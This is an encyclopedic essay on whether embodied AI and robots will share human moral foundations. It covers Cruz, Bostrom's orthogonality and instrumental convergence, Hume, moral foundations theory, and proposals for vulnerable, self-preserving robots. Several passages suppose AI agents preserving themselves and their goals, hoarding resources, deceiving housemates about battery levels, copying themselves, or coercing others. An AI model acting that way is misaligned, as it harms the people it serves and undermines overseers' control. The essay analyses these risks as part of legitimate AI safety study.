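# Shared moral foundations for humans and embodied AI

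## What embodiment and moral foundations mean

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical body, which today usually means a robot that runs on a large trained model. Some philosophers and roboticists expect such machines to share the basic sources of human morality, and others think engineers should build them to do so. Many people accept neither claim. The dispute now has a practical side. In 2026, Tau Robotics began hiring out humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

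A man might tell his household robot to move the heart pills of his elderly father, who lives with him, to a shelf the father cannot reach, and to leave them there until the father apologises for something he said at dinner. The robot could easily do this, but it would hurt the father, and most people would want the robot to refuse. Its makers cannot ensure that it refuses by forbidding it to touch pills, because a parent might ask it to move the bottle out of a toddler's reach. They need a standard of right and wrong that separates the two orders, and it is not obvious where that standard should come from.

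Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) call this kind of robot an explicit moral machine in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of experiments on how people judge machines. An explicit moral machine is likely to face moral dilemmas and needs some way to resolve them. A robot vacuum cleaner that trips the old man is only an implicit moral machine, because its mistakes can do harm but nobody gave it a moral problem to solve. Bonnefon and colleagues call machines "moral agents" without taking a position on whether they really are agents, and talk of a robot "deciding" about the pills can be read the same way.

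### Why intelligence might not be enough

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system's decisions agree with human moral values. People disagree about morality, so the target is unclear. In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Cruz (2019) suggests that if there is no single human morality, it may be enough for a machine's morality to fall within the range found across human societies, so that people could live alongside it much as they live alongside other cultures.

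A robot may not work out for itself that it ought to refuse, however clever it is. The best-known reason for this doubt is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a superhuman planner could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom admits a few exceptions. A very dim system might lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid would probably not stay clever for long.

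David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire supports Bostrom's thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but the man could still plan superbly, and planning is most of what Bostrom means by intelligence. So a robot could have a model that predicts exactly what losing the pills would do to the old man, and still have no motive to leave the bottle where it is.

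All this concerns what is possible in principle, not which goals engineers will give robots. Cruz accepts the logical point but predicts that real machines will turn out aligned. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, which includes the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist in our universe.

Bostrom's companion claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. An agent with a goal for the future has a reason to keep existing until it can achieve it, and to keep the goal from changing. More resources would help it achieve almost any goal. A robot that had to fetch the pills and a robot that had to hide them would both need a charged battery. Pursuing the same means doesn't bring either robot closer to human values, and could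 move it further away where people need the same resources.

One passage in Bostrom, however, offers some support for the other side. He would not be surprised if an alien species had motives related to food, temperature, injury and offspring, or if a social species resented free-riders, because evolved creatures typically have such motives. An artificial mind need not have any of them, and software that can switch bodies or copy itself has little instrumental reason to protect any particular body. A household robot falls between the alien and the software because it has a body that can break and a battery that runs down, but no evolutionary history. Much of the disagreement about embodied AI is over whether having a body can give a machine the kinds of motives that evolution gave humans.

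### Embodied cognition and embodied AI

Embodied cognition is a loose research programme whose members hold that thinking depends on the body and its coupling with its surroundings, as well as on computation in a central system. Cruz lists five of its topics: the shape of the body and its nervous control, the prospects for explaining cognition without internal representations, the evolution of intelligence, the close coupling between agent and environment, and the conscious experience of having a body. One of his examples is a leech studied in a reduced preparation. Without the normal feedback from water, the nerve cells that drive swimming fire too slowly to produce it. When the water is restored, the animal swims. A description of the nerve cells alone would leave out part of what makes swimming happen, and members of the programme hypothesize that much of human thought works in a similar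 way.

Embodied AI is a kind of machine, and an engineer can build one without believing any of this.

Many of these machines now run on vision-language-action models, which, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), take in a camera's view of a scene and an instruction in words, and output commands that steer the robot's movements. In a 2026 review of robot capabilities, the research institute Epoch AI judged folding laundry and tidying a bedroom to be the household jobs closest to real use. The company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans. Cooking was a long way off, and few robots had shown that they could cope with new objects and new rooms. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) presents a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot data and reports an average success rate of 57.4% on RoboCasa365,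 a benchmark of simulated household tasks. In September 2026 the company Figure tried a humanoid in 30 homes that were new to it, where it tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. It completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for an identical network without the pretraining. The network may not count as a vision-language-action model, since it did not start from a vision-language model as its predecessor had, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* also cautions that the numbers are Figure's own and have not been independently peer reviewed. In October 2025, the $20,000 NEO home robot from the company 1X still needed an employee in a virtual-reality headset to control it during complicated chores, according to Fortune (2025).

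A robot can have a body in the engineer's sense and still be rather disembodied by the standards of embodied cognition. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, describe a common three-layer design for humanoids, in which a vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction, a vision-language-action model produces commands, and a low-level controller moves the limbs. Their own system omits the middle layer. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT Astra directed a humanoid around a kitchen that neither had seen before by calling on a library of ready-made skills, such as walking and picking things up. One task was to fetch a user's medicine using stored images of where things were, which takes most of the skill that the order about the pills would require. Another model could also take over the same body. On Cruz's account of embodied cognition, treating the body as a source of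 data for a central system misses the point, because in animals the body and its surroundings take part in the thinking.

Cruz uses "embodied" more loosely, in a different way. He counts a mind in a virtual world as embodied if it perceives and thinks as though it had a body. Better robots are therefore not in themselves evidence that intelligence needs a body, and a conclusion about embodied minds may not apply to a robot that can make a bed.

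### Two senses of "moral foundations"

Cruz uses "moral foundations" to mean the background facts about an agent's situation that make morality necessary. He proposes at least three. Resources are finite, so desires conflict and someone has to prioritize them. Individuals need to coordinate and collaborate to flourish fully. And people live among shared tools, buildings, knowledge and culture, which push them towards common values in a way that private worlds would not. He considers these conditions more fundamental than the dispute between utilitarians and Kantians, and argues from them that embodied AI will come to share the human moral outlook.

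Psychologists use the same phrase for something inside people. In moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first proposed in 2004, human moral judgement starts from several innate sets of quick intuitions. Each gives little more than a flash of feeling when a certain kind of event comes up, and culture then works the flashes into virtues and rules. The response to suffering, for example, supposedly evolved because parents had to look after their young, and cultures later extended it into a general admiration for kindness. The usual list of these psychological foundations has six entries:

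- Care: distress at the sight of someone kicking a dog.
- Fairness: anger at a flatmate who eats everybody's food and never buys any.
- Loyalty: contempt for a man who sells his family's secrets to a newspaper.
- Authority: disapproval of a teenager who swears at her grandmother.
- Sanctity: disgust at a family that eats its pet dog after a car has killed it, a case from Haidt's own research.
- Liberty: resentment of a landlord who tells his tenants whom they may invite.

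Haidt and Joseph's list of moral foundations began with four entries. Haidt later added liberty as a sixth, and a 2023 questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Psychologists still disagree about how well any version holds across cultures.

As Cruz points out, moral foundations theory describes moral judgements but does not justify them. If most people condemn the family that ate its dog, the theory can explain why, but it does not settle whether the family did anything wrong. The robot's owner may well have a similar intuition that it is only fair to punish his father for insulting him. The theory can help explain that intuition, but a robot that simply acted on it would hide the pills.

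A machine could more easily have moral foundations in one sense without the other than a person could. A robot could live under all of Cruz's background conditions and have none of Haidt's intuitions. Cruz acknowledges that engineers need not build AI that starts out helpless and needs parents, which is where care is supposed to have come from. He replies that his own foundations are more basic. That may be right, but they don't determine how agents will treat each other. Two robots that both need the last free charging socket have to deal with each other somehow, and Cruz's list of ways agents might settle such a conflict includes deception as well as sharing.

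### Where the positions divide

Some attempts to close this gap use ideas from biology and psychology. Homeostasis is the process of keeping internal variables, such as energy or temperature, within the range an agent needs to function. Cognitive empathy is knowing another agent's internal state without a change in one's own. Affective empathy is a change in one's own internal state in response to another's. A con artist, for example, needs a lot of cognitive empathy but is more effective without affective empathy.

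There are, roughly, five positions on where the robot's standard should come from:

- It will arrive without special effort, as Cruz argues, because any AI with intelligence like ours will have a body and live in the human world.
- Engineers should give robots vulnerable bodies with homeostatic needs, so that care for others can grow out of a robot's stake in its own survival.
- Robots should develop moral emotions through interaction with people.
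- Engineers should take the standard from human morality as they find it, whether in the results of moral psychology or in human data and written rules such as "robot constitutions".
- Robots should have a morality that differs from the human one.

These positions divide on three questions. The first is whether intelligence needs a body. If it does not, a machine could be highly intelligent without sharing the human predicament, and Cruz's argument would not apply to it. The second is whether humans share a moral foundation. If they do not, anyone who wants to copy human morality into a robot has to choose whose morality to copy. The third is whether a shared predicament produces care. The owner and his father both have bodies, live together and depend on the same household, yet the owner wanted the pills out of reach.

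## The argument that embodied AI will share our moral foundations

Discussions of AI and morality often begin with a machine that has no human values and ask how engineers could give it some. Cruz thinks that anyone who builds a machine with intelligence like ours will find that it already has a moral outlook much like ours, because it will live under the conditions that gave people theirs. He does not number his premises, but his reasoning runs roughly like this:

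1. An AI that is intelligent in the full sense in which people are intelligent must have a body.
2. Anything with a body in our world has to manage with finite resources, needs other agents in order to flourish fully, and lives among shared tools, knowledge and culture.
3. Human morality arises from these conditions.
4. So a fully intelligent AI will share the foundations of human morality, and the values of such machines will vary no more than human values do.

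He uses "full intelligence" to mean the ability to cope with open-ended problems in real settings and in real time, as people and the smarter animals do. Whether this ability requires a body is largely an empirical question, but the argument has problems even if it does.

Cruz limits his conclusion in several ways. He does not claim that intelligent machines will behave well. People share a moral outlook and still do wrong all the time, and he expects the same of AI, whose processor "won't explode if it tries to do something immoral". He thinks people probably will build clever special-purpose devices for immoral ends, but his argument doesn't cover them. He is making a prediction and does not say that anyone ought to build AI with a human outlook. He also doesn't expect AI to arrive with the morality of any particular culture, and he worries that engineers will make it too much a member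 of their own culture.

He claims that a fully intelligent household robot, if asked to put an old man's heart pills out of reach, would see a moral question, and that its answer would fall somewhere within the range of human answers. He doesn't claim that it would refuse.

### How the three conditions lead to moral questions

For each condition, Cruz imagines a world without it and argues that nobody there would need shared values. If resources were unlimited, every agent could satisfy every desire and would never have to rank one above another. In the real world, a robot may need the kitchen socket to charge when its owner needs it for the kettle. They might fight or take turns, or one might trick the other or give up. Whatever happens, each has to take the other's plans into account, and Cruz thinks this leads them to questions about reciprocity, fairness and retribution.

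Cruz's case for cooperation begins with an individual who could achieve everything alone and would have no reason to align its values with anyone else's. People can't achieve everything alone, and to work together they have to acknowledge each other as partners, "noteworthy beyond merely being objects or obstacles". They also think better together, partly through what Cruz calls epistemic actions, which put information into the environment for later use. His main example is writing. A note on the fridge about when the father takes his pills only helps if the reader and the writer share conventions.

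Shared culture matters for a similar reason. If every individual had private tools, knowledge and culture, these could all express that individual's own values. But people live among things that others made, and belonging to a culture includes knowing how to act in it, often through unspoken bodily habits. An AI that lived in the same culture would have to be receptive to its norms, whatever they were.

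This is why Cruz thinks his conditions are more fundamental than Haidt's moral foundations. Haidt's foundations are intuitions that human evolution happened to produce, and a machine that never had a helpless childhood might lack them. Cruz imagines an AI that comes closer than people do to an ideal morality and is "vexed" by human biases, but that AI would still have to share resources and deal with other agents. On his view, the three conditions explain why any group of agents needs a morality, and Haidt's intuitions would be one species' way of meeting that need.

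A condition general enough to apply to any agent determines little about how the agent will behave. Cruz writes that "the need and nature of morality" come from his three conditions. His discussion of the imaginary worlds supports the claim about need. His conclusion also requires the claim about nature, so it depends on the unstated premise that agents living under these conditions will settle on values within the human range. Most of the objections below are to that premise.

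### The charge of isolated cognition

Cruz mainly objects that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, assumes "isolated cognition". He first uses the term for intelligence that works only in closed and idealized domains, such as chess, predicate logic or the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Early AI researchers chose these problems because they were tractable. Critics objected that the methods might not scale up, that programmers might have built in solutions specific to each puzzle, and that many small successes might never add up to general intelligence. Isolated cognition differs from bounded rationality, the idea that real thinkers have limited memory and time, because a thinker with very little memory could still face the whole range of problems the world presents.

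Cruz believes most researchers have accepted this criticism but still treat the body as optional. In Bostrom's picture, a planner can look for good ways to achieve any goal, and neither its body nor the world around it gives it goals. Cruz suspects that people who fear such a planner have noticed that it would escape human limits on memory and speed, and have mistakenly assumed that it would escape all limits, including those that come from living on the same planet as us.

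Others have made similar objections. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) uses embodied cognition to argue that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that includes emotions and desires, and that it isn't clear whether anyone could separate the parts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both serve survival and growth, and that a brilliant machine with an arbitrary goal is therefore highly unrealistic. Both arguments rely on evolved creatures, which Bostrom already grants tend to have familiar motives, so his critics need to show that a machine couldn't become intelligent in another way.

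The charge also confuses having a narrow goal with thinking in isolation. A planner trying to turn the world's steel into paperclips would have to deal with mines, shipping and governments that opposed it, so its thinking would hardly be isolated like a chess program's. On Bostrom's account, a body also gives an agent some goals, such as keeping its battery charged, but he counts these only as means and warns against relying on them for safety. An agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its final goal will stop when something else would serve that goal better. Cruz says that he has found a more substantive kind of convergence, because cooperating agents must treat each other as more than obstacles, but a con artist also treats his victims as more than obstacles.

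Cruz's argument is stronger when he concedes that misaligned AI is logically possible but denies that it is likely. Similarly, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people treat hostile AI as probable when Bostrom's arguments show only that nobody can take moral AI for granted. The warning is fair, but it gives no reason to expect alignment, and for that Cruz has to rely on his three conditions. He also describes his thesis as a matter of likelihood in one place and as "a kind of conceptual inevitability" in another. A claim about likelihood needs evidence from real machines, whereas a conceptual claim depends on what people are willing to call intelligent.

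### Minds that live as if they had bodies

In a footnote, Cruz extends the word "embodied" to minds in virtual worlds that perceive and think as if they had bodies.

This protects the premise that intelligence needs a body, but it weakens the premise that having a body brings the three conditions with it. A programmer could build a virtual house in which the cupboards refill themselves, the agent can do everything alone, and it never encounters anyone else's tools or customs. An agent that learned to live there would perceive the world as if embodied, but it would lack all three conditions that, according to Cruz, make shared values necessary.

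He could reply that he meant virtual worlds that AI and people inhabit together, which is how the footnote describes them. He could also point out that the computers running the virtual house need real chips and electricity. Neither reply makes the body very important. If the agent has to get along with people because it shares a world with them, then sharing the world is what matters. And a chatbot with no body, real or simulated, also needs finite chips and electricity, depends on people, and learned its language from human culture. So either Cruz's argument extends to disembodied AI, or the body must contribute something beyond the three conditions. He mentions one candidate, the bodily feelings such as disgust that seem to influence human moral judgement. But he calls this a fairly modest point and leaves open whether machines could have such feelings.

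### Scarcity, justice and kindness

A robot that shares a house and its limited resources with people might lie about its battery level to keep using the socket. In doing so, it would certainly be taking the other agents in the house into account. Cruz himself lists deception and "literal conflict" among the possible outcomes.

His best reply is that people fight and deceive too, and that human morality exists partly for this reason. Machines would share our problems, and he never said that they would always solve them well. The reply is consistent, but it doesn't establish his conclusion. Even if every intelligent robot faces questions about fairness, some might answer them in ways that no human society would recognize. His reasoning alone allows scarcity to produce either sharing or fighting among artificial agents, but experiments could test which it tends to produce.

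David Hume relied on two of the same conditions in the eighteenth century but drew a narrower conclusion. In *Of Justice*, he imagines a world in which nature gives everyone all they could want. Nobody there would bother with property, just as nobody now divides up the air. He also imagines creatures that can each survive and reproduce alone, and thinks they would be incapable of justice. Cruz could agree with all of this. But Hume's conclusion about the world of plenty covers only justice, which he calls a "cautious, jealous virtue". He expects every other social virtue to flourish there and grow tenfold, so on his account people do not need scarcity to be kind.

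Hume also thought that too much scarcity would suspend justice. After a shipwreck, or in a starving city under siege, people may take what they need to stay alive, whoever owns it. Resources therefore have to be scarce enough for rules to be useful but plentiful enough for people to follow those rules. Cruz says only that resources are finite, which is true both in a household and after a shipwreck.

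Cruz expects scarcity to give rise mainly to the topics of reciprocity, fairness and retribution. In the example of the old man with the heart pills, the son wants the pills moved as retribution, and a robot that understood all three topics very well might still do as he asked. Kindness would give it a reason to refuse, but scarcity does not obviously produce kindness. The need to cooperate looks like a more promising source, because good partners pay attention to each other's needs. But the father is old and ill, and may have little to offer a robot as a partner.

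### Dogs, and what counts as intelligence

Cruz also uses dogs to connect intelligence with morality. He ranks them second only to humans in open-ended intelligence because they can live in the human social world, though he says that bonobos, dolphins, elephants and African grey parrots all have serious cognitive advantages over them. Dogs respond to people's emotions, feel at home in buildings, follow eye contact, and regard human beings as "principal objects in the universe". He thinks any real AI would need these abilities as well as reasoning and language, and that an agent can't enter the human social world without entering its moral life.

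Dogs are awkward evidence for Cruz's prediction that AI with intelligence and a body will automatically share our moral outlook. Wolves also have bodies, compete for food and hunt together, but they aren't safe to leave alone with a baby. Dogs are different largely because people bred them to be. Cruz acknowledges the "massive artificial selective pressure" on dogs but doesn't think their origin affects his point. It does affect his prediction, because it suggests that somebody has to select for a shared moral outlook.

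The example is more useful as a guide to how Cruz uses the word "intelligent". In response to Bostrom's AI, which has arbitrary goals, he says that intelligence too far outside the norm "will not seem like intelligence to us". In his view, such an AI might be clever at pursuing goals, as some animals are, but it would lack the open-ended intelligence that people recognize in a dog. He similarly thinks that a robot without human moral reactions would seem "off". This may be a reasonable way to use the word, but if a robot hides the pills, the father still can't reach them, even if the neighbours decide that the robot was never really intelligent. Bostrom chose a thin definition of intelligence because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, including those that don't meet a richer standard.

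Müller and Cannon (2021) give a better version of Cruz's reply in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The standard argument that AI threatens human survival assumes that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The claim about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goals an agent already has. A person whose parents had raised her to count grains of sand could ask one day whether it was worth doing, and stop. A generally intelligent machine should be able to do the same. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly suggests that the ability to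 work out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence.

This improves on Cruz's reply because it gives a reason why a very intelligent agent might abandon a bizarre goal. Häggström (2021) answers it well in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and the standard it has is its present goal. A machine built to make paperclips, when considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead, will judge by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI offering it a huge number of paperclips to change its goal, but he concludes that the argument for danger requires only instrumental intelligence.

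His paperclip machine is unusually single-minded. People often don't know exactly what they want, which gives them room to change their minds, and a robot that learned from human examples might be similar. Häggström leaves open how often a superintelligent agent would reflect on its final goals. But an agent that can revise its goals might revise them for the worse. Müller and Cannon accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

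Cruz can reply that he set special-purpose machines aside at the start and that his thesis concerns only fully intelligent ones. This keeps the thesis consistent but doesn't answer the objection. He offered the thesis as a reason to think that pessimism about value alignment is overstated, and pessimists worry about powerful machines whether or not those machines deserve to be called intelligent.

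### Tyrants, copies and unequal power

An AI with recognizably human values could still be terrible to live with, because human values include those of tyrants. Cruz would not deny this, since he says that AI will be aligned with people only in the way that people are aligned with one another. He also points out that diverse societies manage to coexist.

But people survive tyrants partly because tyrants are rare, need helpers and eventually die. If one company's model controlled a hundred thousand household robots, the same cruel disposition could appear in every one of those homes. The values of all these machines might lie within the human range, and the typical machine might still be worse than almost anyone the old man has met. Cruz's conclusion is only about the range, but people's safety also depends on which values are common within it and how much power goes with them, which he does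 not address.

Hume argued that whether people owe others justice depends on how powerful those others are. He imagines rational creatures who live among people but are too weak to make people feel their resentment. He thinks people should treat these creatures gently but would not owe them justice, because society "supposes a degree of equality". He adds that Europeans had imagined themselves to be in this position towards Native Americans, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. So the fact that human societies coexist offers little reassurance about cases where one side is far stronger. If AI became strong enough, people might be in the position of Hume's weak creatures.

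Machines can also copy themselves, and according to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), an AI could do so without limit, to make backups or to put more AIs to work on a task. Reciprocity makes sense for an AI only while people have something to offer it. People seldom cooperate with ravens, and AIs far more capable than any human might have as little to gain from cooperating with people. They could still gain by cooperating with each other, which would satisfy Cruz's condition that individuals need other intelligences to flourish, but without including humans.

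Cruz's best reply comes from his account of culture. A robot in a human house can't easily do without the doors, words and medicine bottles that people made. Bostrom describes a mechanism that might help Cruz more. An agent that nobody trusts will miss out on good deals, so its need for partners may give it a reason to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, and to let others verify that it has. This works only if the agent needs partners and they can check its goals.

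*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies how long AI's need for people would favour good behaviour, using a mathematical model in which AI and human populations evolve together. Copies of an AI share software and computers, so one failure can hit many of them at once, and people do much of the work of restoring them. Each copy either gives up some of its resources to help humans or spends everything on reproducing. Each lineage has its own probability of helping, and over time selection favours the probability that produces the highest compounded growth.

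Helping people can work as a kind of insurance for a lineage, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a selfish copy leaves three copies in a normal year and none after a crash, while a helpful copy leaves one in either case, because people restore it. A wholly selfish lineage triples every year until the first crash and then disappears. A wholly helpful lineage never grows. A lineage that is half selfish and half helpful doubles in a normal year and halves in a crash, so it grows in the long run if crashes are rarer than normal years.

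The insurance is worthwhile only if people direct their help towards the copies that helped them. If helpful AI makes human society richer and every AI benefits equally, the helpful ones make the sacrifice and gain no advantage over the rest. This is a problem for Cruz, whose condition is only that individuals do better when they cooperate. Lo and Zhao also find that selection favours not helping at all if people are too poor at telling helpful copies from selfish ones. The same happens if AI becomes too good at restoring itself relative to what humans can do, even when people can tell the copies apart perfectly.

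In Lo and Zhao's model, AI's dependence on people gives them some protection. When AI cannot restore itself, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI population, and under the model's assumptions AI then cannot drive humans to extinction. Nobody has observed this in real machines. The result suggests that the objection from copying and unequal power remains, but has less force against a robot that needs people to repair it. Engineers reduce the need for others whenever they build a machine that can repair or reinstall itself, whereas Cruz treats that need as a settled fact about having a body.

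## The proposal to ground care in a vulnerable body

Engineers usually try to make robots hard to damage. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think this is a mistake if the robots are meant to care about people. In their view, a machine can care about others only if things can go well or badly for the machine itself. An ordinary household robot's battery runs down and its joints wear out, but neither matters to the robot unless somebody designs it so that they do. Supporters of the proposal therefore ask more of engineers than Cruz does, because he expects any fully intelligent machine to develop a human moral outlook anyway.

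### Feeling machines and empathic robots

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio point out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have one overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself. Living things do this through homeostasis. In creatures with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing and help regulate behaviour. A machine that regulated itself in a similar way might acquire a source of motivation and a means of judging its own actions.

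They don't claim that such a machine would have an inner life. Nerdist quotes their conclusion that robots might gain from "acting as if they have feeling", even without inner experience in the human sense. The proposal is easier to test because it predicts behaviour, but a robot could meet the specification and still feel nothing for anyone.

Self-preservation doesn't include concern for others, which a later paper, *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), tries to add. The researchers object that current work on artificial empathy concentrates on recognizing emotions and performing the right response, but leaves out affect. They think this omission promotes sociopathic behaviour. A robot built this way could notice that the old man was upset, say something kind in a soft voice, and put his heart pills out of his reach. The researchers want AI that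 is both artificially vulnerable and fully empathic.

An article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College explains the comparison between AI and sociopaths. Sociopaths feel little or no concern for other people's pain, and AI feels nothing at all. AI is even less inhibited, because sociopaths at least fear what might happen to themselves.

The comparison with human sociopaths raises a difficulty for the proposal, because they too have vulnerable bodies. They get hungry, dislike pain and eventually die. If they still don't care about other people, a vulnerable body can't be enough to produce care, even if it is necessary. Care also requires some connection between what happens to oneself and what happens to others. The 2023 paper proposes vulnerability and empathy together, whereas a longer argument published two years later is meant to show how vulnerability could lead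 to empathy.

### From a fragile body to care for others

The argument for grounding care in a vulnerable body comes from Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*. They restate ideas from Heidegger and Nietzsche in terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent has sensors, actuators that let it act, and a policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do.

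Christov-Moore and colleagues start from the fact that an embodied agent is part of its own environment. Nothing that happens on the board can damage a chess program, but a spilled kettle could change how a kitchen robot's camera, motors or computer works. They call an agent sensitive to whatever can alter its sensors, actuators or policy. The agent is vulnerable to the extent that these alterations bring it closer to a terminal state, which it cannot leave whatever it does.

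Simulated agents reach terminal states all the time, but the experimenter usually resets the simulation, which can't be done with the physical world. Putting a smashed glass jar back together takes far more work than putting its lid back on, and some changes can't be undone at all. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy (roughly, disorder) can't decrease in a closed system. An agent therefore tends to drift towards a terminal state unless it keeps using energy to stay away from one.

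The next step is to give the agent a drive to persist by keeping itself in working order, which the paper calls *conatus*, Spinoza's word. This drive doesn't follow from the two conditions before it. A robot vacuum cleaner is part of its environment and slowly wears out, but it makes no effort to last. The drift explains why an agent that wants to survive has to work at it, but not why it would want to. Animals have the drive because evolution favoured it. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that artificial evolution might have similar effects. Otherwise, an engineer would have to supply the drive.

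A robot with a vulnerable body couldn't foresee every threat, so it would have reason to keep its options open. If it knew only one route to its charger, a laundry basket blocking the hallway could leave it without power. It would also have to plan beyond the next few minutes, and sometimes give up options now to survive later. Sleep leaves an animal nearly helpless for hours, but the animal needs it to stay alive. A person may spend savings that could have bought many other things on one necessary operation.

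Other agents can widen these options, for example by mending the robot's arm, or narrow them by locking the robot in a cupboard. Agents can also pool resources and share information. The robot may therefore come to benefit from keeping other agents alive and able to act. The authors describe care as a general strategy for preserving structure in systems that would otherwise fall apart. They also suggest that a mortal agent can extend its striving beyond its own death by helping others survive.

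They admit that the same reasoning can also lead an agent to force another to serve it, since doing so may give it more options at the victim's expense. They expect the outcome to depend heavily on the environment and the kinds of bodies the agents have.

The paper presents its proposal as a research programme and reports no experiment of its own. It leaves open whether embodiment alone can produce robust concern for others. It is less cautious about its philosophical sources, which it says specify "a necessary path from the predicament of embodiment toward care for others". But one of its own examples shows that the same predicament can lead to coercion instead.

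### How empowerment counts options

"Keeping options open" is vague, so the paper relies on a measure called empowerment, which the computer scientist Daniel Polani, a co-author, helped introduce in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain the idea with a corkscrew in *Empowerment* (2013). Most people would rather own one even when they have no bottle to open, because they prefer to be prepared, and they don't work out every future in which it might be useful.

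The empowerment of an agent in a state *s* is

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here *A* is a sequence of actions, *S′* is the resulting state, and *p(a)* is the probability of choosing each sequence. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. It equals the uncertainty about the resulting state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The formula takes the maximum over *p(a)*, so it uses the mixture of action sequences that would give the agent the most influence, whatever the agent actually does.

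If every sequence of actions has one definite result, no uncertainty remains once the actions are known, and the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot makes three moves, turning left or right each time, and each of its eight possible routes leads to a different room. Its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a locked door cuts off four of the rooms, the robot's empowerment is 2 bits. If its battery is flat, all eight sequences leave it where it is, so it can reach only one state and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

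Different actions add to empowerment only if they have different results. In one standard example, an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put. It has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, but even on an open floor these lead to only 61 different squares, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits. Empowerment also requires control. A robot whose faulty wheels took it to one of the eight rooms at random would have zero empowerment, because its choices would not affect where it ended up.

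*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not reward. An agent that maximizes its empowerment might stand at the top of a cliff because it has the option of jumping there, without ever choosing to jump. In practice, such an agent often calculates how much empowerment it would have after each available action and picks the action with the highest value.

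The result also depends on which differences the designer counts. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the future that an agent seeks to control. If a household robot's sensor covered only its own position and battery, the father's death would reduce its empowerment only if it relied on him to charge it.

Zero empowerment is also a poor definition of death. Every terminal state has it, but a robot locked in a cupboard for the weekend has almost none and may be safe. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that an agent with more empowerment should, on average, be more likely to stay in working order.

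### Building a robot that can come to harm

Man and Damasio suggest using soft robotics to build the body. Soft materials can stretch and tear by degrees, and sensors inside them can measure the extent of the damage. The work they cite includes an electronic skin that detects and locates damage, and electronics that heal themselves. Mind Matters (2020) describes a soft artificial skin that can distinguish a gentle touch from a painful thump, connected to a robot that then signals an emotion. That alone would not make the robot vulnerable, because it could wince when struck and still work as well as before. The 2023 paper criticizes this kind of performance.

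Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to make damage matter to a simulated agent. Every action can draw on a store of energy, which also leaks slowly when the agent does nothing. A damage counter can make the sensors less precise as wear builds up. Motors can weaken, and a joint can stop working. The policy can also deteriorate, for example if stress adds noise to it.

These losses can make each other worse. Suppose that a robot's camera blurs as its battery drains. The robot can still find the charger at 50% charge but may not be able to at 10%, so it has to head there well before the battery is empty. If its wheels were worn, it would have to leave even earlier. Ordinary robots usually recharge at a threshold set by a programmer, but the robot in the proposal would have to learn when to recharge given its own condition.

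The robot would evaluate changes by predicting how likely it is to stay in working order. A change would count as good for the robot if it raised that likelihood and bad if it lowered it. If the predicted likelihood were low and the robot couldn't quickly raise it, that would count as stress, a signal to revise its policy or its model of the world. Things could then go well or badly for the machine, at least in a functional sense. If the machine would also suffer, its makers would have a reason not to build it.

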